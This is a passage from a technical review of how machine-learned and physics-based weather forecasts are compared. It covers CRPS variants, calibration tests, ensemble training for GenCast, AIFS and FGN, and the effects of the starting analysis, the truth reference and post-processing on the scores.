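The score's main weakness is that it measures how good a forecast could be after correction. A model that is always 5 °C too warm scores the same as one without the bias, so the score is little help to someone using the raw output. The correction also uses the outcomes on which the forecast is then scored, which makes forecasts look slightly better than they are. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) checked this by fitting the correction to 2018–2019 and applying it to 2020. For unusually high and low values, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES stayed largely the same. Both studies used a 1.5° grid, and Biegert and colleagues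 warn that moving forecasts to a common grid may remove information, possibly more from some models than from others.

The potential CRPS also treats every grid point separately, which can still favour a blurred forecast. In the two-cell example, suppose it rains on half of all days and both models always predict which days. On those days, one forecasts 5 mm in each cell, and the other puts 10 mm in a cell chosen at random. After recalibration, the blurred forecast for cell A correctly separates dry days from days with a 50% chance of rain. The sharp forecast of 0 mm for cell A mixes dry days with days when the model put the rain in cell B. The potential CRPS is 1.25 mm for the blurred forecast and 1.67 mm for the sharp one, even though both forecasts contain the same information. Recalibrating each cell using the forecasts for both would remove the difference, but the method uses only one.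 Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring values may contain useful information, particularly for precipitation. The method removes the advantage of damping, but not all of the advantage of spatial smoothing. It also does not test whether the forecasts for different places and variables are physically consistent with each other.

### Ensembles built from successive forecasts

Brenowitz and colleagues instead turn each model's archive of single forecasts into an ensemble. Forecasts for the same moment that start at different times differ, much as ensemble members do. To score a five-day forecast for noon on Friday, they combine the forecast that started at noon on the previous Sunday with the four before it and the four after it, all spaced 12 hours apart. The nine members have lead times of three to seven days. They give each member equal weight and use the same procedure for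 every model.

The averaging lets HRES smooth out unpredictable features, as the learned models can. Brenowitz and colleagues tested forecasts from January to October 2018 against ERA5. As single forecasts, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather both had lower RMSE than HRES, and GraphCast's lead grew with lead time. As ensembles, the three models were almost tied for geopotential at 500 hPa and temperature at 850 hPa, in both the RMSE of the ensemble mean and CRPS. Pangu-Weather had the lowest CRPS for geopotential at many lead times. GraphCast's ensemble members were closer together than those of the other models for the same error in the ensemble mean.

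Brenowitz and colleagues trained NVIDIA's learned model SFNO first on single six-hour steps and then on progressively longer forecasts, up to about three days. The longer training greatly reduced the RMSE of single forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa. The CRPS and the RMSE of the ensemble mean improved much less, and the spread between ensemble members fell steadily. Much of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore came from smoothing. GraphCast's training also extends to three days, which probably explains why its lead shrank so much in the ensemble comparison.

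These ensembles are useful only in retrospect, because some members start after the forecast they are supposed to represent. This gives those members an unfair advantage over a real ensemble and makes the CRPS too low. Gneiting and colleagues criticise the method for this and find that their own score reflects the IFS ensemble's performance much more closely. However, every model gets this advantage, so it matters less for ranking them. Equal weighting is also a compromise, since a three-day forecast is usually better than a seven-day one. Brenowitz and colleagues exclude lead times under two days because HRES does not start from ERA5 and so has an initial error against it.

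The two methods give different results for GraphCast partly because recalibration can make up for a forecast that varies too little, whereas an ensemble of such forecasts stays too narrow and gets a worse CRPS. The tests also used different years and variables, so the near tie in the upper air does not contradict GraphCast's clear lead near the surface. The potential CRPS is more relevant to someone who will correct the forecasts statistically, while the spread between successive forecasts matters more to someone building an ensemble from a learned single-forecast model.

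### Separating information from noise

Bonavita and Geer, at ECMWF, split the error itself. They divide the forecast's departure from normal into a part that matches the real pattern and a part that is unrelated to it. The information error is the amount by which the matching part is too small or too large, and the noise error is the size of the unrelated part. The squares of the two add up to the squared error after removal of the average bias. In the units used above,

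information error = |1 − sρ|, noise error = s√(1 − ρ²)

For a forecast with a correlation of 0.6, changing only the strength s gives:

| Strength of forecast departures | Information error | Noise error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (realistic) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.60 (best for RMSE) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 1.67 (exaggerated) | 0.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Damping reduces the total error but increases the information error, so the split shows when an improvement comes only from smoothing. Bonavita and Geer applied it to GraphCast and ECMWF's operational forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025, using ECMWF's analysis as the truth. For geopotential at 500 hPa, GraphCast was still about 12 hours ahead in information error. For temperature near the ground, surface pressure and wind, ECMWF's forecasts were at least as good, which suggests that much of GraphCast's RMSE lead for these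 variables came from lower activity.

Exaggerating a forecast can reduce its information error, just as smoothing it can reduce its RMSE. In the table, the exaggerated forecast has no information error but by far the largest total error. Bonavita and Geer describe the information error as a measure of skill that post-processing cannot improve, but multiplying the forecast departures by a constant would change it. They recommend using it alongside other scores. RMSE and the information error both combine features of all sizes, although small features are usually the first to become unpredictable. Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues, in *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison*, are working on measures that take scale into account.

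Bonavita and Geer's surface results appear to conflict with GraphCast's lead in potential CRPS. Both could be right if GraphCast distinguishes warm days from cold ones well but makes the differences between them too small. Recalibration would correct that, but the raw forecasts would still understate the extremes.

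## Scoring ensembles for accuracy and calibration

Evaluating an ensemble requires checking how close its members come to the outcome and whether the probabilities they imply are well calibrated. If they are, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

### CRPS and the Brier score

Most ensemble comparisons use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For M members x₁ to x_M and an outcome y,

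CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term of the CRPS is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second lowers the score as the members spread out, so that an ensemble isn't penalized for spread that reflects real uncertainty. Lower scores are better, and the score has the same units as the variable. With one member, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

Suppose three members forecast 20, 22 and 24 °C and the temperature is 23 °C. The members miss by 3, 1 and 1 °C, an average of 1.67 °C. The differences between members, counting each pair in both directions, add up to 16 °C, so the second term is 16/18, or 0.89 °C. Subtracting this from the average miss gives a CRPS of 0.78 °C.

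This formula penalises small ensembles. If the members and the outcome come from the same distribution, the expected CRPS is 1 + 1/M times that of an unlimited ensemble. The excess is 33% with three members, 12.5% with eight and 2% with 50. The fair CRPS removes this excess by dividing the double sum by 2M(M − 1) instead of 2M², so that the average no longer counts each member's zero distance from itself. In the example, the second term becomes 16/12, or 1.33 °C, and the fair CRPS is 0.33 °C. Comparisons between ensembles of different sizes should use the fair version.

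For a yes-or-no event such as frost, the Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if frost occurs and 0.09 if it does not. If frost follows such forecasts with a frequency q, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part of the Brier score is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast probability is right, and the second penalises poor calibration. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so it also combines accuracy and calibration in one number.

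### Testing calibration separately

The spread-skill ratio compares how far members differ from each other with how far their mean is from the truth. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the relationship behind it, which leads to

ratio = √( (M + 1)/M × average ensemble variance ) / RMSE of the ensemble mean

A ratio of spread to RMSE below 1 suggests that the ensemble is overconfident, and a ratio above 1 suggests that it is too spread out. A steady bias increases the RMSE, so it can make an ensemble with the right spread look overconfident. Measurement errors have the same effect, so evaluators should subtract their variance from the squared RMSE. If the RMSE is 2.0 °C against thermometers whose errors have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, the forecast error is √(4 − 1), or about 1.7 °C.

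Treating a single analysis as the truth favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times, as Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues point out in *GenCast* (2023). Near the start of the forecast, an ensemble would score best if every member equalled the analysis, even though the analysis is uncertain.

A rank histogram counts where the outcome falls among the ordered members. Three members create four slots, and in the example 23 °C falls in the third, between 22 and 24 °C. Over many forecasts, if the ensemble is calibrated, the outcome falls in each slot equally often. A U shape means the outcome is too often near or beyond the extremes, so the ensemble is too narrow. A dome means it is too wide, and a slope indicates bias. The PIT (probability integral transform) histogram is the equivalent for forecasts given as continuous distributions. It records the probability each forecast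 gave to values up to the outcome, and these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A reliability diagram plots how often an event happened against its forecast probability. If frost follows 60 of 200 forecasts that gave it a 30% chance, the point lies on the diagonal, where the observed frequency equals the forecast probability. Small ensembles tend to look overconfident on this diagram even when their members are realistic.

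A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. A forecast that each night gave the long-term frequency of frost for that date would be well calibrated, but it would not distinguish cold nights from mild ones.

### Good scores with poor calibration

An ensemble can have the better CRPS and the worse calibration. The table compares two large ensembles whose members and errors follow normal distributions, with all values except the ratio in °C:

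| Ensemble | RMSE of the mean | Spread | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.38 | 0.93 |
| B with its spread corrected | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

B's CRPS is 18% lower than A's, although B's spread is much too large. When its ensemble mean is 2 °C above freezing, B forecasts an 18% chance of frost, but frost occurs only 11% of the time. Correcting the spread improves the CRPS by only 3%, so the problem would be hard to detect from the score alone.

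An ensemble can also pass the calibration tests and still give unreliable probabilities. Dirkson and Buehner show that a spread-skill ratio of 1 and a flat rank histogram are necessary for reliable probabilities but not sufficient. Suppose an ensemble's mean typically departs from normal by 5 °C, and the real weather departs by only 80% as much, plus a random error of 2 °C. The mean then overshoots by typically 1 °C (20% of 5 °C), so its RMSE is √(1² + 2²), or 2.24 °C. If the spread is also 2.24 °C, the ratio is 1, and with normal distributions the rank histogram is flat. But when the ensemble mean is 10 °C above normal, the outcome averages only 8 °C above. The ensemble gives a 50% chance of temperatures more than 10 °C above normal, but they occur only 16% of the time.

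The fault stays hidden because the ensemble is too warm on warm days and too cold on cold ones, and these errors cancel out. A reliability diagram for unusual warmth would reveal it, as would a rank histogram of the warm forecasts alone. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking at each location whether the members have the same variance and long-term mean as the truth, and whether they correlate with the truth as strongly as with each other. They also warn that tuning an ensemble only to match its spread to its error can make its forecasts worse.

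### Training a network to produce an ensemble

Developers train learned ensembles in two main ways. One is diffusion, which GenCast uses. In training, its developers add random noise to the real change in the weather over 12 hours, and the network learns to remove the noise. To forecast the next 12 hours, GenCast starts from pure noise and refines it in 20 steps, which take 39 runs of the network. A 15-day ensemble member covers 30 of these 12-hour periods, so it needs 1,170 runs.

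GenCast is also trained to minimise squared error, but its members stay sharp because the network removes the noise gradually. In the earlier example, where 10 mm of rain will fall in either cell A or cell B, the network's best estimate at first is 5 mm in each. If the random noise happens to favour A, each step makes the partly cleaned map stronger evidence that the rain will fall there. By the end, little uncertainty is left to average over, so the member has 10 mm in A and none in B. Another member, with different noise, puts the rain in B.

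The alternative is to train directly on CRPS. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how ECMWF did this for the model behind AIFS ENS. The network makes two or four forecasts from the same starting state, each with different random noise, and training adjusts the network to lower their joint CRPS. In the two-cell case, if every member forecasts 5 mm in each cell, the fair CRPS is 5 mm per cell. If each member instead puts 10 mm in one cell chosen at random, the fair CRPS averages 2.5 mm per cell, so this training rewards sharp members that differ from one another.

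The fair CRPS has a flaw as a training target. In a two-member ensemble, if one member forecasts the outcome of 23 °C exactly, the score is zero even if the other forecasts 40 °C. Lang and colleagues therefore train on a mix of 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary CRPS, which raises the score in this example to 0.21 °C.

CRPS training also scores each place separately. Members that put rain in both cells or in neither would average the same 2.5 mm, though neither map is possible. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind dealt with this in FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. Each member gets only 32 random numbers per time step, and these affect the whole globe. With so few numbers controlling 87 million output values, varying neighbouring places together is probably the easiest solution for the network to learn.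 The method leaves some artefacts, including faint honeycomb patterns in high-altitude humidity.

Both kinds of training preserve detail. *Data-driven ensemble forecasting with the AIFS* (Alexe, Lang and colleagues) reports that ensemble members are about as detailed after ten days as after one, whereas forecasts from the AIFS version trained on squared error become smoother.

### GenCast against the IFS ensemble

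GenCast was the first learned model to clearly beat the IFS ensemble. Its developers at Google DeepMind, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, report in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024) that it had a significantly lower CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time, and on 99.6% of those beyond 36 hours. The largest gains, of 10–30%, were often in the first three to five days, for surface variables and for temperature and humidity in the lower atmosphere. The developers acknowledge that the 1,320 combinations are not independent. They left precipitation out of the main results because they did not trust ERA5's rainfall data.

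The test compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and the IFS for 2019. The IFS ensemble then had a grid spacing of 0.2°, which ECMWF refined to 0.1° in 2023. GenCast started from ERA5 and was scored against it, while the IFS ensemble was scored against HRES-fc0, the HRES field at lead time zero. Alet and colleagues later compared an operational version of GenCast with the IFS ensemble for 2023, using HRES-fc0 as the truth for both, and found that GenCast kept its advantage. This later comparison answers the main objections to the original test, though it also comes from Google DeepMind.

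Price and colleagues also built a version without diffusion that makes single forecasts from slightly altered starting states. It matched or beat the IFS ensemble on 82% of targets, so much of GenCast's advantage in CRPS does not depend on diffusion. But this version was consistently overconfident, while GenCast's spread-skill ratio was very close to 1. Price and colleagues also tested whether GenCast's maps were coherent by scoring averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across. GenCast had a lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble on about 98% of these 5,400 targets.

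### AIFS-CRPS and WeatherNext 2

Lang and colleagues compared AIFS-CRPS with the 9 km IFS ensemble from February to September 2024. Both had 50 members and started from the same set of initial conditions. AIFS-CRPS was 5–20% better for most upper-air variables, and its 0.25° version was also better for most surface variables when checked against weather stations. AIFS-CRPS was less accurate than the IFS ensemble at altitudes of about 16 km and above, and its precipitation forecasts were better only for roughly the first eight days. In July 2025, ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% for the operational AIFS ENS.

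For geopotential at 500 hPa north and south of the tropics, AIFS-CRPS had a lower CRPS than the IFS ensemble, but its spread was too large and matched its errors less well than the IFS ensemble's did. Lang and colleagues think the spread is too large because ECMWF perturbs the starting states by an amount suited to the IFS. AIFS-CRPS makes smaller errors and probably needs smaller perturbations.

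For WeatherNext 2's headline result, Alet and colleagues compared its model, FGN, with GenCast rather than the IFS ensemble, using 56 members from each for 2023. FGN had a lower CRPS on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average and up to 18%. Its spread-skill ratio was close to 1. It also improved on GenCast by 8.7% for area averages, so training on each location separately did not degrade the spatial patterns in its forecasts.

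Tests by other groups give less consistent results on calibration. NVIDIA's *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports that GenCast's spread was mostly too large in 2020, whereas its developers found it very slightly too small in 2019. NVIDIA's own model was overconfident between about one and eight days ahead. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) compares ensembles on 112 start dates in 2023 and 2024. Randomly altering the weights of single-forecast models produced very uneven ten-day spread-skill ratios: 0.66 for SFNO, 2.5 for AIFS and 3.2 for GraphCast. Three ensembles trained probabilistically, including AIFS ENS, had a range of ratios that included SFNO's, so at least one of them was also clearly overconfident. Probabilistic training therefore does not guarantee good calibration, and users should check it for their own variable and lead time.

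### Ensembles of thousands of members

Learned models need so little computation that they can run far larger ensembles than physics-based models. In *Huge Ensembles Part II*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) made 7,424 forecasts for each day of summer 2023, using 29 separately trained versions of the SFNO model with 256 altered starting states each. One day's ensemble took 45 minutes on 256 graphics processors.

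Increasing the ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members improved the CRPS by less than about 5%. This is consistent with the formula, which puts a perfect 58-member ensemble within 2% of an unlimited one. The larger ensemble is mainly useful for estimating the chance of rare events. In a forecast for Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of 58 members exceeded a threshold for extreme heat, a probability of 17% with a 95% confidence interval of 8.6–28%. With 7,424 members, the probability was 18% and the interval 17.1–18.9%. These intervals cover only sampling error, so the 18% could still be wrong if the model is biased.

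Fewer outcomes also fall outside the range of a larger ensemble. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (Risser, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) found that 5.8% of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of the 50-member IFS ensemble, compared with 0.6% for the 7,424-member machine-learned ensemble. Much of this difference comes from size alone. Even with perfect calibration, about 4% of outcomes fall outside the range of a 50-member ensemble, half above its highest member and half below its lowest. With 7,424 members, only 0.03% should fall outside, so the larger ensemble missed at least 20 times as many outcomes as it would with perfect calibration.

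Across 30% of the land, the huge ensemble produced hotter extremes than Risser and colleagues could extrapolate statistically from smaller physics-based ensembles. They see this as evidence that small ensembles understate the worst case. Model error could also explain this, because SFNO receives no information about the land surface, such as soil dryness. These studies come from the group that built the ensemble, at Berkeley Lab, NVIDIA and partner institutions.

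### Forecasts two to six weeks ahead

Beyond two weeks, forecasters usually predict weekly averages and express them as departures from the model's own climate. This removes the model's steady biases, which changes how models compare. Lang and colleagues tested an eight-member AIFS-CRPS ensemble against the IFS on 260 start dates from 2018 to 2022. It scored better than the IFS on raw values for many variables near the surface and in the lower atmosphere, largely because its biases were smaller. When the two were compared on departures, it was better for two to three weeks and then about equal.

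ECMWF's newer model for this range, AIFS-SUBS, takes 24-hour steps so that fewer errors build up. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) tested it on 2007–2011, years kept out of training. It broadly matched the IFS in fair CRPS for weeks 2 to 6, but was notably worse for some tropical variables, including temperature near the ground, in weeks 5 and 6. Its clearest gain was for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a large area of cloud and rain that moves eastwards around the tropics over several weeks. Its forecasts of the cloud part of this pattern stayed useful for eight days longer than the IFS's.

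The most demanding test is the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit forecasts before the weather happens. They give probabilities for five categories of temperature, pressure and precipitation three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF runs the competition and also enters it. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five models beat a forecast based on past climate at both lead times in autumn 2025, and seven did so the following winter.

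The leading entry, MicroDuet, uses machine learning to correct the IFS's forecasts. It significantly outperformed the IFS for every variable and lead time over the two seasons. Its developers report in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) that it also beat the corrected physics-based forecasts of six weather agencies in the autumn. The best purely learned model, a version of AIFS, was significantly better than the IFS only for precipitation. At this range, the strongest evidence therefore favours correcting physics-based forecasts with machine learning over replacing them.

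## Matching the starting data, the test period and the reference for truth

One forecast can score better than another because it started from better data, was tested on an easier season or was compared with a reference dataset that resembles it. Evaluators need to match these conditions, or at least know how much each mismatch changes the scores, before they can attribute a difference in scores to the models.

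### The starting analysis

Most early learned models started from ERA5, while HRES started from ECMWF's operational analysis. ERA5 has an advantage because it uses more observations from after the start time. Its assimilation windows run from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC and from 09:00 to 21:00, so its state for 00:00 draws on nine hours of later observations. The operational analysis for 00:00 uses observations only up to 03:00. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) cites a test by GraphCast's developers that shows the effect. GraphCast's RMSE was up to 5% lower when it started at 00:00 or 12:00 than at 06:00 or 18:00, when ERA5 includes only three hours of later observations.

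An advantage of a few percent can therefore come from the starting data alone. At the shortest lead times, the test barely measures forecasting, because a six-hour forecast from 00:00 predicts the weather at 06:00 but starts from a state that already reflects observations made at 09:00.

Starting both models from the operational analysis removes this advantage, but a network trained only on ERA5 then receives data that differ from its training data. Developers deal with this by fine-tuning the network, which means briefly continuing its training on operational analyses. This works only until the analysis changes. Slides from ECMWF (2026) show AIFS Single 1.0 forecasting blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault ECMWF calls "rain pox". ECMWF traces it at least partly to a new IFS cycle that changed the soil moisture in the starting data.

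Evaluators can also match the starting data by running the physics-based model from ERA5. ECMWF has run such forecasts with the 2016 version of the IFS on a 0.25° grid. For a learned model that starts from ERA5, they provide a baseline with the same starting data, though one that is easier to beat than the current IFS.

### Versions of both models

The IFS changes about once a year, and not every score improves. In pre-release tests of the cycle introduced in May 2026, Chevallier and colleagues found that ensemble forecasts of temperature two metres above the ground improved by 1–5% outside the tropics but got worse by 1–5% in the tropics. Forecasts of precipitation and of wind ten metres above the ground got worse by 1–3%, partly because the ensemble's spread had shrunk. A learned model whose wind forecasts scored 2% worse than the old cycle's could therefore match the new cycle without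 having changed.

On the day of that upgrade, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Anyone comparing these models with the current IFS has to find or make other runs, and should check how well the models perform when started from the new analysis.

### Training years and the test year

Test dates must lie outside the data used to train a model, fine-tune it and choose its settings. The safest test uses only dates later than all of that data, as a real forecast does. Google Research's *FAQ* for the WeatherBench 2 website shows that developers differ on this. The GenCast versions listed there trained only on data up to the year before each test year, whereas WeatherMesh 4, from the company WindBorne, trained on 1971–2019 and 2021–2023 and was tested on 2020. Data from 2021 contains some information about 2020, because the first days of 2021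 follow directly from the last days of 2020 and slow influences such as ocean temperature carry over for months. The benefit is probably small, but operational forecasters have no later data to train on.

Fine-tuning a model on more recent data moves its training cut-off later, which can make it overlap with an earlier test period. Training for the first operational version of AIFS ENS ended with data from 2023, and ECMWF tested it from March 2024 to March 2025. Fine-tuning for version 2 extends through 2024, so ten months of the old test year are now training data. ECMWF's published scorecards for version 2 instead cover January to March 2026. Those months don't overlap with the training data, but they cover only one season.

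### ERA5 as the reference for truth

Scoring against ERA5 can favour a model that learned ERA5's errors in training. Suppose the true temperature is 10 °C at a place where ERA5 is always 1 °C too warm, so ERA5 gives 11 °C. A learned model forecasts 11.2 °C and the IFS forecasts 10.3 °C. The learned model scores better against ERA5, with an error of 0.2 °C compared with 0.7 °C for the IFS, but its error against the true temperature is 1.2 °C, compared with 0.3 °C for the IFS.

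The IFS also begins its forecast with an error against ERA5, because it starts from a different analysis. For most variables this error matters less as lead time grows, but Rasp and colleagues found that it persists for temperature near the ground, probably because of a consistent difference between the two datasets.

ERA5 can also be badly wrong on particular days. Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*, found an error in ERA5 over the Ethiopian Highlands, where GraphCast's six-hour forecasts were about 5 °C colder than ERA5 on some mornings. The error occurred on 7% of dates in 2014–2016, almost always at 06:00 UTC, and affected an area roughly 1,000 km across.

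A scheme separate from 4D-Var produces ERA5's temperature near the ground by adjusting the background forecast towards the 50 nearest station reports. If a station has no report for 06:00 UTC, the scheme can use one from up to three hours earlier or later. In Ethiopia, 06:00 UTC is mid-morning, when the temperature climbs quickly, so a report from the wrong hour can be several degrees off. The scheme usually removes these reports because it rejects any that differ from the background by more than 7.5 °C. When some pass the check, ERA5's temperature jumps across the whole region, because there are few other stations to outweigh them.

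ECMWF's operational analysis had the same fault, so an evaluator using either dataset would have penalized correct forecasts. GraphCast had largely learned to ignore the faulty morning data, although Christensen and colleagues found a small loss of skill in the region.

### HRES-fc0 and other operational analyses

Google describes HRES-fc0, the initial step of an HRES forecast, as a form of operational analysis that differs slightly from ECMWF's main one. The main analysis includes an extra step that assimilates surface data, so the two differ mostly in temperature near the ground.

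HRES starts with no error against HRES-fc0, whereas a model that starts from ERA5 already has some. Part of this advantage can persist later in the forecast because the IFS's biases remain in the analysis where observations are sparse. If the IFS is too warm over remote ocean, for example, its forecast and the reference can both be too warm, and the score then doesn't include the shared error. A learned model fine-tuned on operational analyses gains part of the same advantage.

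A common compromise is to score each system against its own analysis. This removes the penalty at the start, but the two systems are then scored against different estimates of the truth, and one estimate may be harder to predict than the other.

### Weather stations and balloons

Measurements avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on a forecast model. Their main weakness is uneven coverage. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) used 9,246 stations, of which 81% were north of 20°N, in a third of the globe's area. The tropics, which cover another third, had 9% of the stations. An unweighted average over all stations therefore mostly measures how well forecasts perform over northern land.

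A station also measures one point, while a forecast gives a value for a whole grid cell. Suppose this mismatch has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and two models have errors of 1.0 and 1.2 °C for the cell average. Their RMSEs at the station are √(1.5² + 1.0²) and √(1.5² + 1.2²), or 1.80 and 1.92 °C, so a 17% difference in forecast error becomes a 6% difference at the station. Haiden shows that the mismatch dominates the station error for temperature at short lead times, and the forecast's own errors dominate later. A finer grid has a smaller mismatch, which helps someone who wants a forecast for that spot.

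Differences in elevation add to the mismatch, especially in mountains. If the nearest grid cell is 300 m lower than the station, the forecast will usually be too warm. The scheme behind ERA5's near-surface temperature corrects for this at 4.5 °C per kilometre, or 1.35 °C for 300 m. The real rate varies with the weather, and temperature can even rise with height on a calm winter night, when cold air collects in valleys.

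The results also depend on the time of day, which a single figure for "mountain stations" would not show. ECMWF's *Verifying 2 m temperature forecasts in wintertime anticyclonic conditions* reports that in winter 2024/25, AIFS Single's RMSE for midday temperatures 1.5 days ahead was more than 15% lower than the IFS's over flat parts of Europe. Over complex terrain, AIFS Single did particularly well in the evening. However, in Haiden's test of midnight temperatures five days ahead, AIFS was less accurate than the IFS in mountainous areas.

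### The AIFS ENS scorecard

ECMWF's year-long test of the first operational AIFS ENS shows how much the reference can matter. Its scorecard compares AIFS ENS with the IFS ensemble up to 15 days ahead, using IFS analyses, radiosondes (instruments carried by weather balloons) and surface stations as references.

In the upper air, AIFS ENS was generally more accurate than the IFS ensemble, by up to 25%. It could look worse at early lead times when scored against IFS analyses, but ECMWF found no such deficit against radiosondes or stations. The likely reason is that scoring the IFS against its own analysis gives it an advantage. For temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up, AIFS ENS was worse against both IFS analyses and radiosondes. The gap was smaller against radiosondes, so the weakness is real but scoring against the analyses exaggerates it.

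Lang and colleagues compared two versions of the same model, with grids of 0.25° and 1°. For wind and temperature at 850 hPa, the finer version looked worse against analyses but much better against observations.

At surface stations, AIFS ENS was better than the IFS ensemble for temperature at every lead time and for daily precipitation during the first half of the forecast. The IFS ensemble was better for wind ten metres above the ground.

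The IFS's own surface analysis may partly explain the temperature result. Haiden points out that AIFS was trained on this analysis, and that its short-range temperature forecasts are better than the IFS's near the ground but not at 850 hPa. The analysis adjusts temperatures towards station reports, but an IFS forecast can drift back to the model's bias. A network trained to predict the analysis probably learns some of that correction.

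Kocsis and Baran independently confirmed the wind result. In their test of forecasts from 13 September to 30 November 2025, the CRPS of AIFS ENS was 4.6% worse than that of the IFS ensemble one day ahead and 3.7% worse at ten days. They suggest that the coarser AIFS grid is partly responsible, because they took each forecast from the grid point nearest the station. In an earlier ECMWF test, AIFS had scored better for station wind in the tropics and north of them. That test used different months and probably a different mix of stations, which was enough to change which model scored better.

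### What version 2 changed

ECMWF built AIFS version 2 to match the new IFS cycle, which represents snow on sea ice differently and so changed near-surface temperatures in the Arctic analysis. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, 2026) had only five months of prototype data from the new cycle for fine-tuning. When they used only these data in a final fine-tuning step, the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new analysis properly. Mixing the new data with older operational analyses worked better.

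The verdict on version 2 depends on how the comparison is set up:

| Comparison of AIFS Single v2 with v1.1, January–March 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Each starts from its own analysis, old or new, and is scored against it | v2 up to 30% worse for near-surface temperature in parts of the Arctic |
| Both start from the new analysis and are scored against it | v2 better overall |

The first comparison shows how the scores changed on the day of the upgrade. The second shows whether retraining helped, given that the analysis was going to change anyway. Chantry and colleagues report the same pattern for AIFS ENS, and say that the losses are less evident when forecasts are scored against observations. On that measure, AIFS ENS v2 still generally beat the new IFS for Arctic temperature near the ground.

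AIFS Single v2 also smooths its forecasts less, which slightly raises their RMSE. Its developers accepted the higher error because they consider the sharper forecasts more useful.

### Correcting both forecasts first

Weather services and energy companies often correct raw forecasts with past measurements from the place they care about, which is called post-processing.

Kocsis and Baran tested how this changes the comparison for wind. They used ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), a standard method that turns an ensemble into a probability distribution:

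wind speed ~ N₀(μ, σ²), with μ = a + b² f̄ and σ² = c² + d² S²

Here f̄ is the ensemble mean and S² is the variance of its members. N₀ is a normal distribution cut off at zero, since wind speed can't be negative. The coefficients a and b correct the bias, and c and d correct the spread. Kocsis and Baran fitted all four separately for each station and lead time, choosing the values that gave the lowest CRPS over the previous 60 days.

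At a sheltered station, for example, the ensemble mean might be 6 m/s and the variance 1. If the fit gives a = −0.5, b² = 0.7, c² = 1 and d² = 1.2, then μ is 3.7 m/s and σ is about 1.5 m/s. The chance of more than 6 m/s is then about 50% in the raw ensemble and 6% in the corrected forecast.

The correction made more difference than the choice of model. Both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a simple baseline built from each station's latest 50 observations until they were corrected, when both became significantly better than the baseline up to day 11. The correction also cut the IFS's lead over AIFS ENS at day 1 from 4.6% to 2.7%, and the IFS was then significantly ahead only up to day 4 and at day 15. AIFS ENS was very slightly ahead from day 5 to day 12, but not significantly. A second correction method, quantile regression, gave very similar results.

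This is good evidence that correction can remove most of the IFS's advantage for station wind, at least in one autumn and for version 1. Whether AIFS ENS would keep its advantage for temperature is less clear, because Kocsis and Baran know of no earlier study of post-processed AIFS ENS forecasts and the evidence is indirect. ECMWF attributes the gains of AIFS ENS to smaller random errors as well as smaller biases, and a simple bias correction would not remove the gain from smaller random errors. GraphCast also kept its lead over HRES near the surface after recalibration in the test by Gneiting and colleagues. AIFS ENS will therefore probably keep some of its temperature advantage after correction, though likely less than the raw scores suggest.

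### Grid and delivery time

Evaluators usually average forecasts onto a common grid of 1.5°, about 170 km at the equator. Each grid box covers 225 cells of a 0.1° model or 36 of a 0.25° model. Rasp and colleagues found that relative differences between models stay consistent across evaluation grids. However, they warn against concluding that a finer model is no more accurate, because averaging removes the detail it adds.

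Most studies match forecasts by nominal start time and ignore when users receive them. HRES forecasts arrived 5.75 to 7 hours after their nominal start. ERA5's 00:00 state uses observations up to 09:00, so a forecast from it could not begin until two hours after the complete HRES forecast was out. In ECMWF's 2025 evaluation, the learned models' upper-air lead over the IFS was only about a third of a day, so a six-hour difference in delivery would matter a great deal. The fairest test for a user compares the newest forecasts available when the user has to decide.

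### Enough independent cases

Weather persists from day to day, so successive forecasts are not independent tests. The usual approach takes the difference between the two models' scores on each date and asks whether its average could be zero. If successive differences have a correlation of r, then n forecasts are worth roughly

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

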